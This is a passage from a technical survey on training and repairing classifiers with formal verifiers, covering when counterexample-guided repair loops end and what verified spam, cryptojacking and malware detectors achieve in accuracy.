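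Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance, 36 of which violated at least one of their safety properties. ART produced versions of all 36 that were proved to satisfy their properties, and it succeeded for 34 without splitting. The proved versions had an average accuracy of 96.1%, measured against the original networks' answers. On a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide, the network trained with ART was proved to satisfy 481 of 500 properties, leaving 19 unproved, compared with 328 proved for the original network. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%.

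Researchers disagree about whether bounds or counterexamples are the better training signal. When Lin and colleagues trained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples alone, most still violated their properties after 20 passes through the data. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, reports that a flight controller trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Wei and colleagues found the opposite for a database index with 145,000 keys. Adding counterexamples led to a proof in 4 hours, while training with a loss that used the verifier's bounds had not produced one after 24.

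Wei and colleagues suggest that counterexamples work well when a network has few inputs, because the search can cover more of the space. That cannot be the whole explanation, since ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. Each group also compared its preferred method with its own version of the alternative. Developers of a spam classifier with 15 features would probably need to try both methods. They could also combine them by adding a penalty for known counterexamples to the loss from the bounds.

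### Why adversarial training does not end in a proof

Adversarial training also alternates between finding violations and correcting them, but it uses a falsifier instead of a verifier. The falsifier's search is faster, so developers can run it at every training step. Training ends when time runs out or the falsifier finds no more violations, but neither outcome proves that none remain.

A gradient-based attack can miss even the violation in the links example. Suppose it starts from the pair (0.5, 1.5), where the score rises from 1 to 3. To make the score fall, the attack raises the first number and lowers the second until both equal 1. The drop in score is then 0 and no small step increases it, so the attack stops. It would have to start from a different pair to find the violation at (2, 5).

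Falsifiers are still useful inside a loop that ends with a verifier. The verifier α,β-CROWN starts with a gradient-based attack, then tries quick bounds, and uses branch and bound only if neither gives an answer. Early in training, when violations are common, the attack alone may find enough counterexamples for repair.

### SMiLE: verifying only the simple parts

All these methods require a lot of computation when the verifier has to analyze a large network repeatedly. Francobaldi and Lombardi designed SMLE to avoid this, and Francobaldi and colleagues extended it as SMiLE to cover properties of pairs of inputs.

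A SMiLE network starts with an ordinary network of any complexity, which converts the input into an intermediate vector. A linear last layer converts the vector into a score. Two much simpler models read the same input and calculate a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the vector. Clipping replaces any entry outside its limits with the nearer limit, so the last layer always receives values inside the limits.

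The verifier can therefore ignore the complex network. It searches for two inputs, and two vectors within their limits, that together violate the property. This search is a mixed-integer program whose size depends on the two simple models and the last layer, so enlarging the complex network would not make the proof harder. If the program has no solution, the property holds for the whole network.

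We can apply this to the original links filter, with w = −3, by treating its score as a vector with one entry. Suppose the lower limit is 0.8x and the upper limit is 0.8x + 0.5. A message with two links originally scored 4, but its limits are 1.6 and 2.1, so its score drops to 2.1. A message with five links originally scored 1, but its lower limit is 4, so its score rises to 4. The clipped scores for zero to five links are 0, 1.3, 2.1, 2.9, 3.2 and 4, so adding a link never lowers the score.

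The verifier would still report a violation. It can compare the two-link message with itself, choose 2.1 for one copy and 1.6 for the other, and find a drop of 0.5. This counterexample is spurious, but the verifier cannot detect that without analyzing the complex part. Training removes the violation anyway, which Francobaldi and colleagues call over-enforcement.

For monotonicity, over-enforcement makes a proved SMiLE classifier only as expressive as its simple parts. As the search is defined, every input can be compared with itself, so a proof requires the limits to leave no room for the score to vary at any input. The limits alone then determine the score, and the complex network has no effect on it. Properties that tolerate a change of up to ε in the score are less restrictive, because the complex network can still move the score within a band of width ε.

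### How SMiLE is trained

Training has three phases. The first trains the complex network and both limits to fit the data, and penalizes limits that cross. In early experiments without this phase, the lower limit often rose above the upper one, which blocked most of the gradients and made training fail.

The second phase trains for accuracy and adds a penalty for the current counterexample. The penalty's weight grows while the violation persists. The program searches for a new counterexample only after it has repaired the old one. A small shift in the limits could make a counterexample invalid without solving the problem, so the program records whether each entry was at its upper or lower limit and applies the penalty at that limit's new value.

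The third phase does not use the training data. It alternates between searching for a counterexample and making a small repair, until the solver shows that no counterexample exists. Unlike the original SMLE, it changes the limits as well as the last layer. Repairing only the last layer had made the score almost constant when the property concerned pairs. If the solver runs out of time, it can still give an upper bound on the size of any remaining violation, a weaker guarantee that may be useful.

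### What SMiLE achieved

Francobaldi and colleagues trained 39 models on a laptop, and all of them ended with a proof that covered the whole input domain.

Nine of the models tested monotonicity. Each had to approximate a curve of the form y = x + α·sin(ωx), which has one input and, for most of the chosen values of α and ω, falls in places. The researchers describe the models' accuracy as acceptable even where the data clearly contradicted monotonicity. The simple parts had 32 ReLU units each, which is plenty for a curve with one input, so this experiment is weak evidence about a spam classifier with 15 features.

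The fairness experiments used another 15 models and three datasets, on repeat offending (Compas), law school admission (Law) and local crime rates (Crime). The property limited how much a model's output could change when only the recorded race of a person or area changed. The models were more accurate than those from CertiFair, an earlier method that also trains with a verifier but does not guarantee the property. Their largest change in output on the test data was generally no larger than that of CertiFair's models. A platform could use a similar property to limit how much an account's language setting, for example, affects a safety classifier's score.

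The remaining 15 models had to recognize the digit zero in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. If no pixel changes by more than δ, the score may not change by more than ε, for any two possible images. A prediction whose score is more than ε away from the decision boundary is therefore safe from any such change, and checking this takes a single comparison. The table compares SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, a method that trains on a verifier's bounds around the training images and has to verify each new image separately:

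| Allowed change per pixel (δ) | CROWN-IBP, correct | CROWN-IBP, correct and verified | SMiLE, correct | SMiLE, correct and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.10 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 90.6% |

SMiLE took about 2.1 hours to train on average, compared with 3.9 for CROWN-IBP, and it predicted and verified the whole test set in 0.03 seconds instead of 11.2. CROWN-IBP was more accurate at every distance, and its lead in verified accuracy widened from about 2 to more than 8 percentage points. The last figure for SMiLE is also weaker than it looks, because a classifier that always answered "not zero" would be correct and perfectly robust on the roughly 90% of MNIST images that don't show a zero.

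## Does the cycle of counterexamples and repair always end?

The repair loop ended with a proof for all 39 SMiLE models, but this does not show that such a loop must end. A loop can run forever, with a new counterexample after every repair. It can also stop without a proof, because time runs out or because no parameters satisfy all the stored counterexamples. Even a loop that reaches a proof may produce a classifier that no longer catches spam. Most known theorems concern only whether the loop stops.

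### When the number of inputs is finite

If a classifier can receive only finitely many inputs, the cycle must end. Every repair must satisfy all the stored counterexamples, so a complete verifier can never return the same one twice, and the possible counterexamples eventually run out.

For example, ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 feature vectors. A property of single inputs can then have at most 1,024 counterexamples, and a property of ordered pairs at most 1,024², or about a million. For monotonicity, the limit falls to 10 × 512 = 5,120 pairs, because it is enough to compare vectors that differ in one feature.

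The loop may need far fewer rounds than the limit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) tested it on small programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven AND, OR or XOR gates. The loop had to find gates that reproduced a hidden table of 256 answers, so it could meet at most 256 counterexamples. It needed 10.42 checks on average and never more than 35. Trying the same programs in the same order, without using counterexamples to skip any, took 1,094 checks on average.

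The argument requires exact repair, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It also fails for real-valued features, because there are infinitely many values between any two. Computers store only finitely many numbers, but 15 features of 64 bits each allow up to 2⁹⁶⁰ (about 10²⁸⁹) combinations, so the limit has no practical value.

### Repair as optimization

Boetius and colleagues study the real-valued case by writing repair as an optimization problem:

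minimize J(θ), subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here θ are the model's parameters, and J is the quantity developers want to keep small, such as the error on the training data or the size of the change. The function g is negative exactly when the model violates the property at x. Since X contains infinitely many inputs, the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces this problem with a series of easier ones, each with only the constraints from the counterexamples found so far.

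If the loop ends, its last solution is also optimal for the full problem. Removing constraints cannot raise the minimum J, so a solution that is best under some of the constraints and satisfies all of them is best under all of them. In the links example, the smallest change to w that repaired the pair (2, 5) made the filter monotone everywhere, so no smaller change could have made it monotone.

For linear models, Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. When each feature has a lower and an upper limit, the possible inputs form a box, and a linear function reaches its lowest value at a corner of that box. With 15 features, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 corners, and none can be a counterexample twice. The proof also covers a single ReLU unit and a single unit with an S-shaped output, which is a common form of linear classifier. If the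 other features are fixed, raising one feature moves the unit's output in only one direction. We can therefore move each feature of any counterexample to one end of its range, and so reach a corner, without making the violation smaller.

A full network can have its worst violation anywhere. The worst pair for the links filter is (2, 5), and the 2 lies inside the domain, at the point where the score starts to fall. If training could also move that point, the worst pair would move with it, and we could no longer list the possible counterexamples in advance.

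### Two loops that never end

Boetius and colleagues also construct cases in which the loop fails even though a solution exists. In the simplest one, the model has one parameter θ, the input x can be any real number, and

g(θ, x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1, with J(θ) = ReLU(−θ)

Suppose θ starts at 0. The verifier returns x = 0, where g is −1. Raising θ to 1 repairs this counterexample and keeps J at 0. The verifier then returns x = 1, the next repair raises θ to 2, and so on. Setting θ to −1 would satisfy the property for every x, but J would then be 1. The loop never reaches this solution, because a larger θ always repairs the stored counterexamples while keeping J at 0.

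This failure depends on the unbounded domain. If x could not exceed 1,000, the same sequence would end at θ = 1,001. Developers of a spam classifier can avoid this particular problem by capping features such as follower count.

The other case has a bounded domain, but the verifier may return any counterexample, not just the worst one. The model computes θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and J is the absolute value of θ. The solution is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, one repair is enough. But it could instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and the cycle never ends.

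Neither construction settles whether the loop always ends in the case that matters most for feature-based classifiers, a full network with a bounded domain and a verifier that returns the worst counterexample. Boetius and colleagues left this question open in 2023, and it appears to remain open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of ending. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper when explaining that repair by fine-tuning means giving up such guarantees.

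### What happened in experiments

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, so the theory might seem to be a reason not to use them. Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on four sets of networks, using the same verification program in both modes. They checked local robustness for the digit and collision networks, a safety rule over part of the domain for ACAS Xu, and a limit on prediction errors for the database indexes.

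| Networks | Repair cases | Repaired, worst counterexample | Repaired, first counterexample | Median accuracy, worst | Median accuracy, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, digits | 50 | 96% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Database indexes | 50 | 92% | 92% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Collision prediction | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% |

Searching for the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair rounds, but on the two larger kinds of network each search took so long that the whole process was usually slower. All the extra failures on those networks came from the three-hour time limit. The other failures occurred when the repair step could not remove the counterexamples already found. No run took an unusually large number of rounds, which would have suggested an endless loop.

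A gradient-based attack helped further on the digit network. Calling the verifier only after the attack could find no more counterexamples was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs. On ACAS Xu, the same attack generally found no counterexamples, although the networks had them.

These results are encouraging for small networks, but none involved a property that compares pairs of inputs over a whole domain, as monotonicity does. Even a loop that ends can take a long time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, a counterexample-guided tool for control problems, often needed many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes through the training data.

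### Asking for more than the verifier checks

Making the repair stricter than the verifier can force the loop to end. In the example with θ − x, suppose each repair must make the result at least 0.01 at every stored counterexample. The next counterexample must then be more than 0.01 above the last, so at most 100 repairs are possible, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022) uses such a gap to prove that its loop ends. That loop searches for functions that show a physical system is stable.

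The argument extends to full networks if developers limit how steep the score can become. Suppose a repair leaves a margin of 0.1 and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. A new counterexample must then be more than 0.05 away from every stored one, and a bounded domain can hold only finitely many such points. This doesn't settle the open case, because the argument requires a steepness limit that holds throughout training and a repair that always achieves the margin. The limit on the number of rounds can also be enormous. With 15 features between 0 and 1 and a spacing of 0.05, it is 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. The repair program used by Boetius and colleagues required a margin of 0.0001, which may have helped their loops to end.

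For monotonicity, the gap between repair and verification has to come from loosening the verifier's check. Two identical messages always get the same score, so no repair can create a margin between them. The repair can forbid any drop in score while the verifier allows drops of up to, say, 0.01. The proof then guarantees only that raising a feature never lowers the score by more than 0.01.

If the verifier is stricter than the repair, the loop may never end. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyzes this problem for a verifier that checks a grid of points and uses a limit on slope to cover the space between them. Suppose a links filter has a slope of at most 2 in either direction, the grid has a point every half link, and we want to prove that the filter never scores above 5. Every message is within 0.25 links of a grid point, so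 the verifier accepts the filter if all 11 grid points score at most 4.5. If each repair also brings the stored points down to 4.5, the loop ends after at most 11 counterexamples, provided that some filter of this kind meets the requirement and training always finds one.

Now suppose training only requires scores of at most 4.8, and the filter's highest score is 4.7, at a grid point. The property is true, but the verifier rejects the filter. Training has nothing to correct, so the same filter returns to the verifier in every round. A finer grid would solve this, because the verifier would need a smaller margin for the inputs between grid points. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for a method that divides the domain into cells. If all the required conditions hold with some margin, the method can verify them once the cells are small enough.

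Preciado also describes an endless sequence in which, each time the verifier requires a larger margin, training multiplies the whole function by a larger number. The required margin then grows by the same factor, so the function remains unproved. This did not happen in Preciado's main experiments.

### Limiting what repair can change

Developers can also make the loop end by allowing fewer kinds of repair. If repairs change only the last layer, the score is linear in the weights, and each counterexample to monotonicity rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2017) describes a method for such constraints that proposes, in each round, the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of remaining weights. A counterexample that rules out this center removes at least 1/r of the set's volume,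 where r is the number of weights.

The method assumes that the solutions, if any exist, fill at least a small ball. For 16 weights and a starting set with the volume of a ball 10,000 times as wide, the paper's formula gives at most about 2,300 rounds. The drawback is that the center of the set may not be the most accurate choice on the training data.

Kresse and colleagues prove a stronger result for controllers, models that choose actions for a machine. Their controllers divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take the same action throughout each cell, so a repair only has to assign new actions to some cells. Their method, ReachECO, calculates which states the machine could reach. If it finds a possible accident, it looks for a safer action at that step or an earlier one. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a separate solver searches for one assignment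 that satisfies every repair.

The termination theorem shows that the method ends if there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and if the solver always finds a joint assignment when one exists. The result is either a proved controller or the answer "unknown". If the verifier's approximations allow a proved controller, the method is guaranteed to find one only when it searches every possible action, which Kresse and colleagues call largely aspirational.

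In experiments, ReachECO repaired all five controllers for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead and proved them safe for an unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when the only safety information it had was the definition of a collision. A controller for steering a car had caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible accident after three time steps. Changing the controller's action in 39 cells was enough to prove it safe, although the original danger may have come from the verifier's approximations.

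A spam classifier could use a similar design by dividing each feature into ranges and giving each combination of ranges a single score. Ten ranges for each of 15 features would create 10¹⁵ combinations, so this would be practical only if the program could store and check large groups of combinations together.

### When no model satisfies the property

Sometimes the stored counterexamples contradict each other. If the repair step solves its problem exactly and finds no solution, then no model of the chosen type can satisfy the property, because the full property includes all the stored constraints. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) uses this test to rule out a class of functions using a finite set of samples. If gradient descent finds no solution, that proves much less, because gradient descent may have missed one.

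Boetius and colleagues measured this difference on 100 linear models for database indexes, where an exact solver can decide whether a repair exists. When the property allowed a prediction to be at most 100 positions off, the exact method repaired 72% of the models, so no repair existed for the rest. SpecRepair, which uses gradient descent, repaired 58%, and their version of Ouroboros repaired 30%. These two programs failed on many models that had a valid repair, although the researchers limited them to two and five rounds. When the property allowed errors of up to 150 positions, the exact method repaired 97% of the models.

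A contradiction may come from the model's limits or from the properties themselves. Suppose the links filter must block every message with one link, and it blocks at scores of 3.5 or more. It gives such a message a score of 2 whatever the value of w, so changing w can't help, but raising the first weight to 3.5 would. Lu's programs were limited in the same way. When the loop could change only the four gates next to the inputs, it could reach just 81 of the 2,187 possible target tables, and better counterexamples could not have increased that number. By contrast, requiring a filter to block messages with two links and allow those with four contradicts monotonicity in any model that uses only the number of links.

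Deciding in advance whether a repair exists may be harder than verification. Wurm considers repairs that change at most k parameters. If the new values must come from a finite grid, deciding whether such a repair exists is in a class one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. If the values can be any real numbers, Wurm can place the problem only in a class based on polynomial equations and inequalities, because the unknown weights may multiply each other. Wurm conjectures that each version is as hard as any problem in its class. Some repair tools search over real numbers and then round the result, which changes the problem, so the rounded model needs its own proof.

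### When the proof leaves a useless classifier

Monotonicity requirements alone can never contradict each other, because a network can satisfy them all by giving every input the same score. The danger is instead that the loop approaches a constant classifier and ends with a valid proof.

Suppose the training data contains 100 messages with two links, of which 80 are spam, and 100 with four links, of which 20 are spam. A classifier trained on the number of links to minimize squared error would give the first group a score of 0.8 and the second a score of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it would classify 160 of the 200 messages correctly. Monotonicity requires the second score to be at least as high as the first, and the best scores under that condition are 0.5 for both groups. The classifier must then block all 200 messages or none of them, and either way it classifies only 100 correctly. The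 optimization has worked correctly, but accuracy falls because monotonicity contradicts the pattern in the data.

Repair can also flatten the scores when the data does not require it. The smallest correction for a pair that violates monotonicity is to make its two scores equal. If the penalty for counterexamples far outweighs the training error, or if the final repairs ignore the training data, many such corrections can remove real differences between the scores of harmful and harmless messages. Francobaldi and colleagues saw nearly constant scores when they repaired only the last layer to satisfy properties of pairs of inputs.

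A repair can satisfy other properties without changing any label. For example, a stability property might require that changing one feature never moves the score by more than 0.1. If the threshold is 0, dividing every score by a large enough number satisfies this property and leaves every label the same. The proof would be correct, but the classifier would be no harder to evade.

Developers can guard against these outcomes by measuring, after each round, how much spam the classifier catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. If that amount falls below a preset minimum, they can stop the loop and reconsider the property or the features. In the example with 200 messages, a feature that records whether the recipient subscribed to the sender might resolve the conflict. Monotonicity in links applies only between messages with the same value for that feature, so the filter could give newsletters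 a low score and still raise every message's score as its links increase.

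## What has been proved for classifiers of spam and malicious websites?

The 2021 work by Chen and colleagues is still the closest test of the loop on abusive content. They trained 15 classifiers on three datasets: websites that secretly use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency (cryptojacking), spam accounts on Twitter, and spam links in tweets. They proved that each classifier has the properties its training required. One of the account classifiers has all five properties they defined, but misses nearly a fifth of the spam accounts in the test set.

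### Properties from an attacker's costs

Chen and colleagues chose the properties by estimating what it costs an attacker to change each feature. They analyzed 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, and accounts with longer names cost $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers.

A feature counts as low-cost if an attacker can set it to almost any value without much time, effort or money. Eight of the 15 account features are low-cost, including the length of the profile description and the share of tweets with links. The classifier shouldn't rely too heavily on any of these eight.

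Monotonicity suits features that are cheap to change in only one direction. For example, a spammer can have fewer followers for free but has to pay to gain more. For other features, the direction is based on what looks suspicious, so the score is not allowed to fall when an account follows more users or posts a larger share of links.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) turns this reasoning into a theorem. It calls a detector robust if no change available to the attacker turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. A detector is guaranteed to be robust if none of these changes lowers any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. The paper also states a converse, that any robust detector can be written in this form with suitable features. But the detector's own verdict would be such a feature, so the converse doesn't help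 developers find useful ones.

Proportions often fail the first condition. A spammer can lower the share of tweets with links by posting more tweets without links, and a score that is monotone in this share may then fall. The features also depend on each other. When an account follows more users, it raises its ratio of followed users to followers, a separate feature for which Chen and colleagues did not require monotonicity. The proof of monotonicity keeps that ratio fixed, so it doesn't rule out a drop in the score when both features change.

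### The five properties

In the table, f(x) is the classifier's score, and an account is classified as spam if its score is 0 or above. The confidence p(x) is that score converted to a number between 0 and 1. J is a set of low-cost features, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. Each property must hold for all pairs x and x′.

| Property | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and the other features are equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
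| Stability | x and x′ differ only in feature j | \|f(x) − f(x′)\| ≤ c |
| High confidence | x and x′ differ only in J, and p(x) ≥ δ | f(x′) ≥ 0 |
| Redundancy | x and x′ differ only in the groups J₁ to J_M, at least one of these groups is unchanged, and p(x) ≥ δ | f(x′) ≥ 0 |
| Small neighbourhood | \|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\| ≤ ε·σᵢ for every feature i | \|f(x) − f(x′)\| ≤ c·ε |

Under the high-confidence property, an attacker cannot reverse a verdict that the classifier gives with a confidence of at least δ. For Twitter accounts, Chen and colleagues set δ to 0.98 and allowed the attacker to change any one low-cost feature. With the standard conversion from score f to confidence p, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), a confidence of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89. If changing a low-cost feature never lowers a score by more than 3.89, an account that starts at 3.89 or higher cannot fall below 0, where the verdict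 would change. Training enforces this limit for all accounts, which is stricter than the property requires, because doing so removes counterexamples faster.

The redundancy property extends the protection to groups of features. The four groups for Twitter accounts cover the lengths of the name and description, the number of tweets, links, and mentions of other users. A spammer who changes features in only one group, such as links, must not be able to overturn a high-confidence verdict.

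The small neighbourhood property covers slight changes to all features at once. It limits how much the score can change but allows the label to change, since requiring the label to stay the same under every such change would force every input into the same class.

The protection these properties give depends heavily on their constants. The Twitter classifiers had a stability limit of 8, so changing one low-cost feature could still get a spam account with a score of 7.9, or 99.96% confidence, classified as genuine. The small neighbourhood property allowed the score to change by up to 5 for accounts and up to 15 for links. The high confidence property is stricter, but it doesn't protect against changes to a spam account that the classifier rates at 97%.

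### Rules that a solver can check

Chen and colleagues used a model they call a logic ensemble instead of a neural network. It is a list of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when all its conditions are met. One rule in their cryptojacking example adds −1.99 if a website has at most one web worker (a background process in the browser) and doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for running code at high speed. Any decision tree can be written this way, with one rule for each leaf, but the rules don't have to form a tree.

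This design makes the set of cases finite. Each condition compares one feature with a threshold, so two websites that meet the same conditions get the same score, even if their feature values differ. The verifier gives each condition and each rule a variable that is 0 or 1. Extra constraints exclude impossible combinations, such as a website that has fewer than two web workers but not fewer than four.

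As with neural networks, the verifier uses a second copy of the variables for x′. Each copy's score is the sum of the numbers from its active rules. Because this sum is linear in the variables, an integer-programming solver can search for violations of any of the five properties.

### A booster and a fixer

Training alternates between a booster and a fixer. The booster uses the program XGBoost to add a decision tree, to make the model more accurate. The fixer then repairs the whole model until the verifier finds no more violations, before the booster adds another tree.

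In the cryptojacking example, the verifier finds two websites that both use WebAssembly. One has a single web worker and the other has three, but the first gets the higher score. Only one rule applies to each website. If these rules add R₁ and R₂, the repair has to satisfy

R₁ ≤ R₂

This constraint repairs every pair of websites that activates the same two rules, not just the pair that the verifier found. The fixer keeps the constraint for all later rounds.

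Gradient descent cannot train conditions that are either true or false, so the fixer replaces them with smooth approximations. After each training step, it moves the numbers R to the nearest values that satisfy all the stored constraints. After one pass through the data, it restores the exact rules and runs the verifier again. In the cryptojacking example, one repair is enough. In another example, changing the share of links for an account with 2,000 followers changes the score by 1.31, above the limit of 1. The first repair corrects that pair of inputs, but the model still isn't stable and needs more rounds of repair.

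Searching for counterexamples took most of the time. The solver's time limit started at 30 seconds and grew exponentially if the solver reached no answer. Long solving times are a common difficulty. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) notes that verifiers for such models sometimes run out of time or memory, and proposes training trees with a structure that is easier to verify.

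For the classifier with all five properties, Chen and colleagues made the search easier by restricting the features in the first five rounds. The first tree used only features that no property mentioned, so it satisfied all five from the start. The next two trees left out the low-cost features, and the two after that left out the features that had to be monotone. Only the sixth and last round used every feature and repaired violations of all five properties together.

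### Does this algorithm always end?

Chen and colleagues state that their algorithm is guaranteed to terminate, but they give no proof. They add that it may not find a classifier, because it returns "Failure" if the stored constraints contradict each other.

That cannot happen for these five properties, because if every rule adds 0, all scores are equal and every constraint on the numbers R is satisfied. The algorithm can therefore end only by finding a model with all the required properties, so guaranteeing that it ends would also guarantee that it succeeds, which is more than they claim.

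The guarantee would hold if training changed only the numbers R, because there are finitely many combinations of active rules, and once the fixer has stored a constraint for two combinations, they cannot produce another counterexample. But training also changes the conditions. If a threshold moves from 5 to 6, an old pair may activate different rules, and the stored constraint then no longer prevents it from violating the property. Developers could restore the guarantee by freezing the conditions after a certain number of rounds, but the classifier might then give every account the same score.

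All 15 models reached a proof. In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the published code on the Twitter accounts, and after 24 hours it had not produced a model that satisfied the small neighbourhood property. Chen and colleagues reported a median training time of 29 hours for that dataset, so this result isn't evidence of an endless loop.

### What the properties cost

The datasets contain 4,000 websites with 7 features each, 40,000 accounts with 15 features, and 422,672 links with 25 features. Median training times were 25 minutes, 29 hours and 3 days, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost models. The table gives the test results for accounts and links:

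| Required property | Spam accounts caught | False alarms, accounts | Spam links caught | False alarms, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Monotonicity, built into XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Monotonicity, by repair | 83.2% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 5.4% |
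| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.8% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% | not tested | not tested |

Developers who need only monotonicity can use an XGBoost option instead of the loop. The option restricts each tree so that the result is monotone by construction, and it produced more accurate classifiers than repair did on both datasets. The loop is useful for the other four properties, which no earlier method could guarantee over the whole input space.

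Some of the lost accuracy comes from the training method rather than the properties. The model with all five properties ranked spam accounts above genuine ones more reliably than the model repaired for monotonicity alone, even though monotonicity is one of the five. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the schedule of features. Stricter constants also reduce accuracy. Lowering the stability limit from 8 to 2 reduced the share of spam accounts caught from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to 2.9%.

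A simpler defense would be to drop the low-cost features. An ordinary tree model without them caught only 79.9% of spam links. The classifier with the high-confidence property could still use these features and caught 97.6%, but its false alarm rate was more than three times that of the XGBoost baseline.

For cryptojacking, requiring a single property did not measurably reduce accuracy compared with XGBoost. Each model caught every malicious site in the test set and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. Requiring four properties together raised the false alarm rate to 3.2%, or about 19 of the roughly 600 harmless sites instead of 2.

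Of those four properties, the high-confidence one adds nothing, because it applies only from 98% confidence and no website can reach that level. The stability limit for this dataset was 0.1 for each of the seven features, so the scores of any two websites can differ by at most 0.7. Since the classifier gives some websites a score below 0, none can reach 0.7, which corresponds to a confidence of about 67%.

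### The spam that a proved classifier misses

The reported accuracy figures imply that slightly more than half of the 4,000 test accounts were spam. The classifier with all five properties therefore missed about 380 spam accounts, compared with about 270 for the XGBoost baseline.

None of these missed accounts is a counterexample, because all five properties compare two versions of an account. High confidence and redundancy apply only when the classifier already classifies an account as spam with at least 98% confidence. If a spam account starts with a score of −2, the classifier can satisfy every property and still fail to flag it.

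Some of the misses come from the data. Chen and colleagues couldn't obtain several features from the original dataset, and their first models wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine accounts. They reduced this to about 2% by giving spam accounts less weight in training, so the models catch fewer of them.

The 81.6% comes from a random split of one dataset, while the proof covers all possible inputs. If spammers change their behavior, the classifier will still have the five proven properties but may catch much less spam.

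### Faster repair with REGLO

Fu and colleagues' method, REGLO, repairs a neural network after ordinary training. It handles properties that limit how much the output may change when the input changes by a bounded amount, such as the small neighbourhood property. If two inputs violate such a limit, the network's output must be steep somewhere between them. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, so REGLO can search for steep regions instead of violating pairs. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer that satisfies the limit in all the regions found so far.

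The links filter from the earlier sections shows why one repair may not be enough. Its score is 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2). Suppose we require that adding or removing one link change the score by at most 1. The slope is 2 up to two links and −1 beyond, so only the first region is too steep. The smallest repair lowers the first weight from 2 to 1. But that makes the slope beyond two links 1 − 3 = −2, which is now too steep. Changing the second weight from −3 to −2 repairs both regions. The highest possible score is then 2, so a filter with a threshold of 3.5 would block nothing until developers lowered the threshold.

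For ReLU networks, Fu and colleagues prove that this process ends with the property satisfied. Changing only the last layer doesn't move the boundaries between regions, so there are finitely many regions to repair. A repair always exists, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the repaired classifier is useful.

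REGLO took 3.5 minutes on the Twitter accounts. The repaired network caught 94.6% of the spam accounts but wrongly flagged 9.2% of the genuine ones. The model that Chen and colleagues trained for the same property caught 83.9% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. On a platform with 1,000 spam accounts among 100,000, REGLO's network would catch about 110 more spam accounts but wrongly flag about 6,600 more genuine ones. Developers could raise the network's threshold without a new proof, because the property limits only differences between scores. Fu and colleagues don't report how much spam it would then catch.

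The results for links are more favorable to REGLO. It took 8.7 minutes, caught 99.0% of the spam links and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the others, about the same as the XGBoost baseline. But it doesn't cover monotonicity, and larger networks can have too many regions to search completely. In that case, Fu and colleagues rely on random samples of regions, which cannot guarantee the property for the whole network.

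### Monotone malware detectors and deployment

More recent work on malware often guarantees monotonicity through the model's design, without a verifier or a repair loop. The newest example is MalSets, a detector for Android apps that Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) describe in *More Is Never Less*. It treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A neural network converts each string into a vector, and MalSets keeps the highest value in each position across all the strings. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima with no negative weights. Adding strings can raise a maximum but never lower it, so for an app S and any finite set of added strings o,

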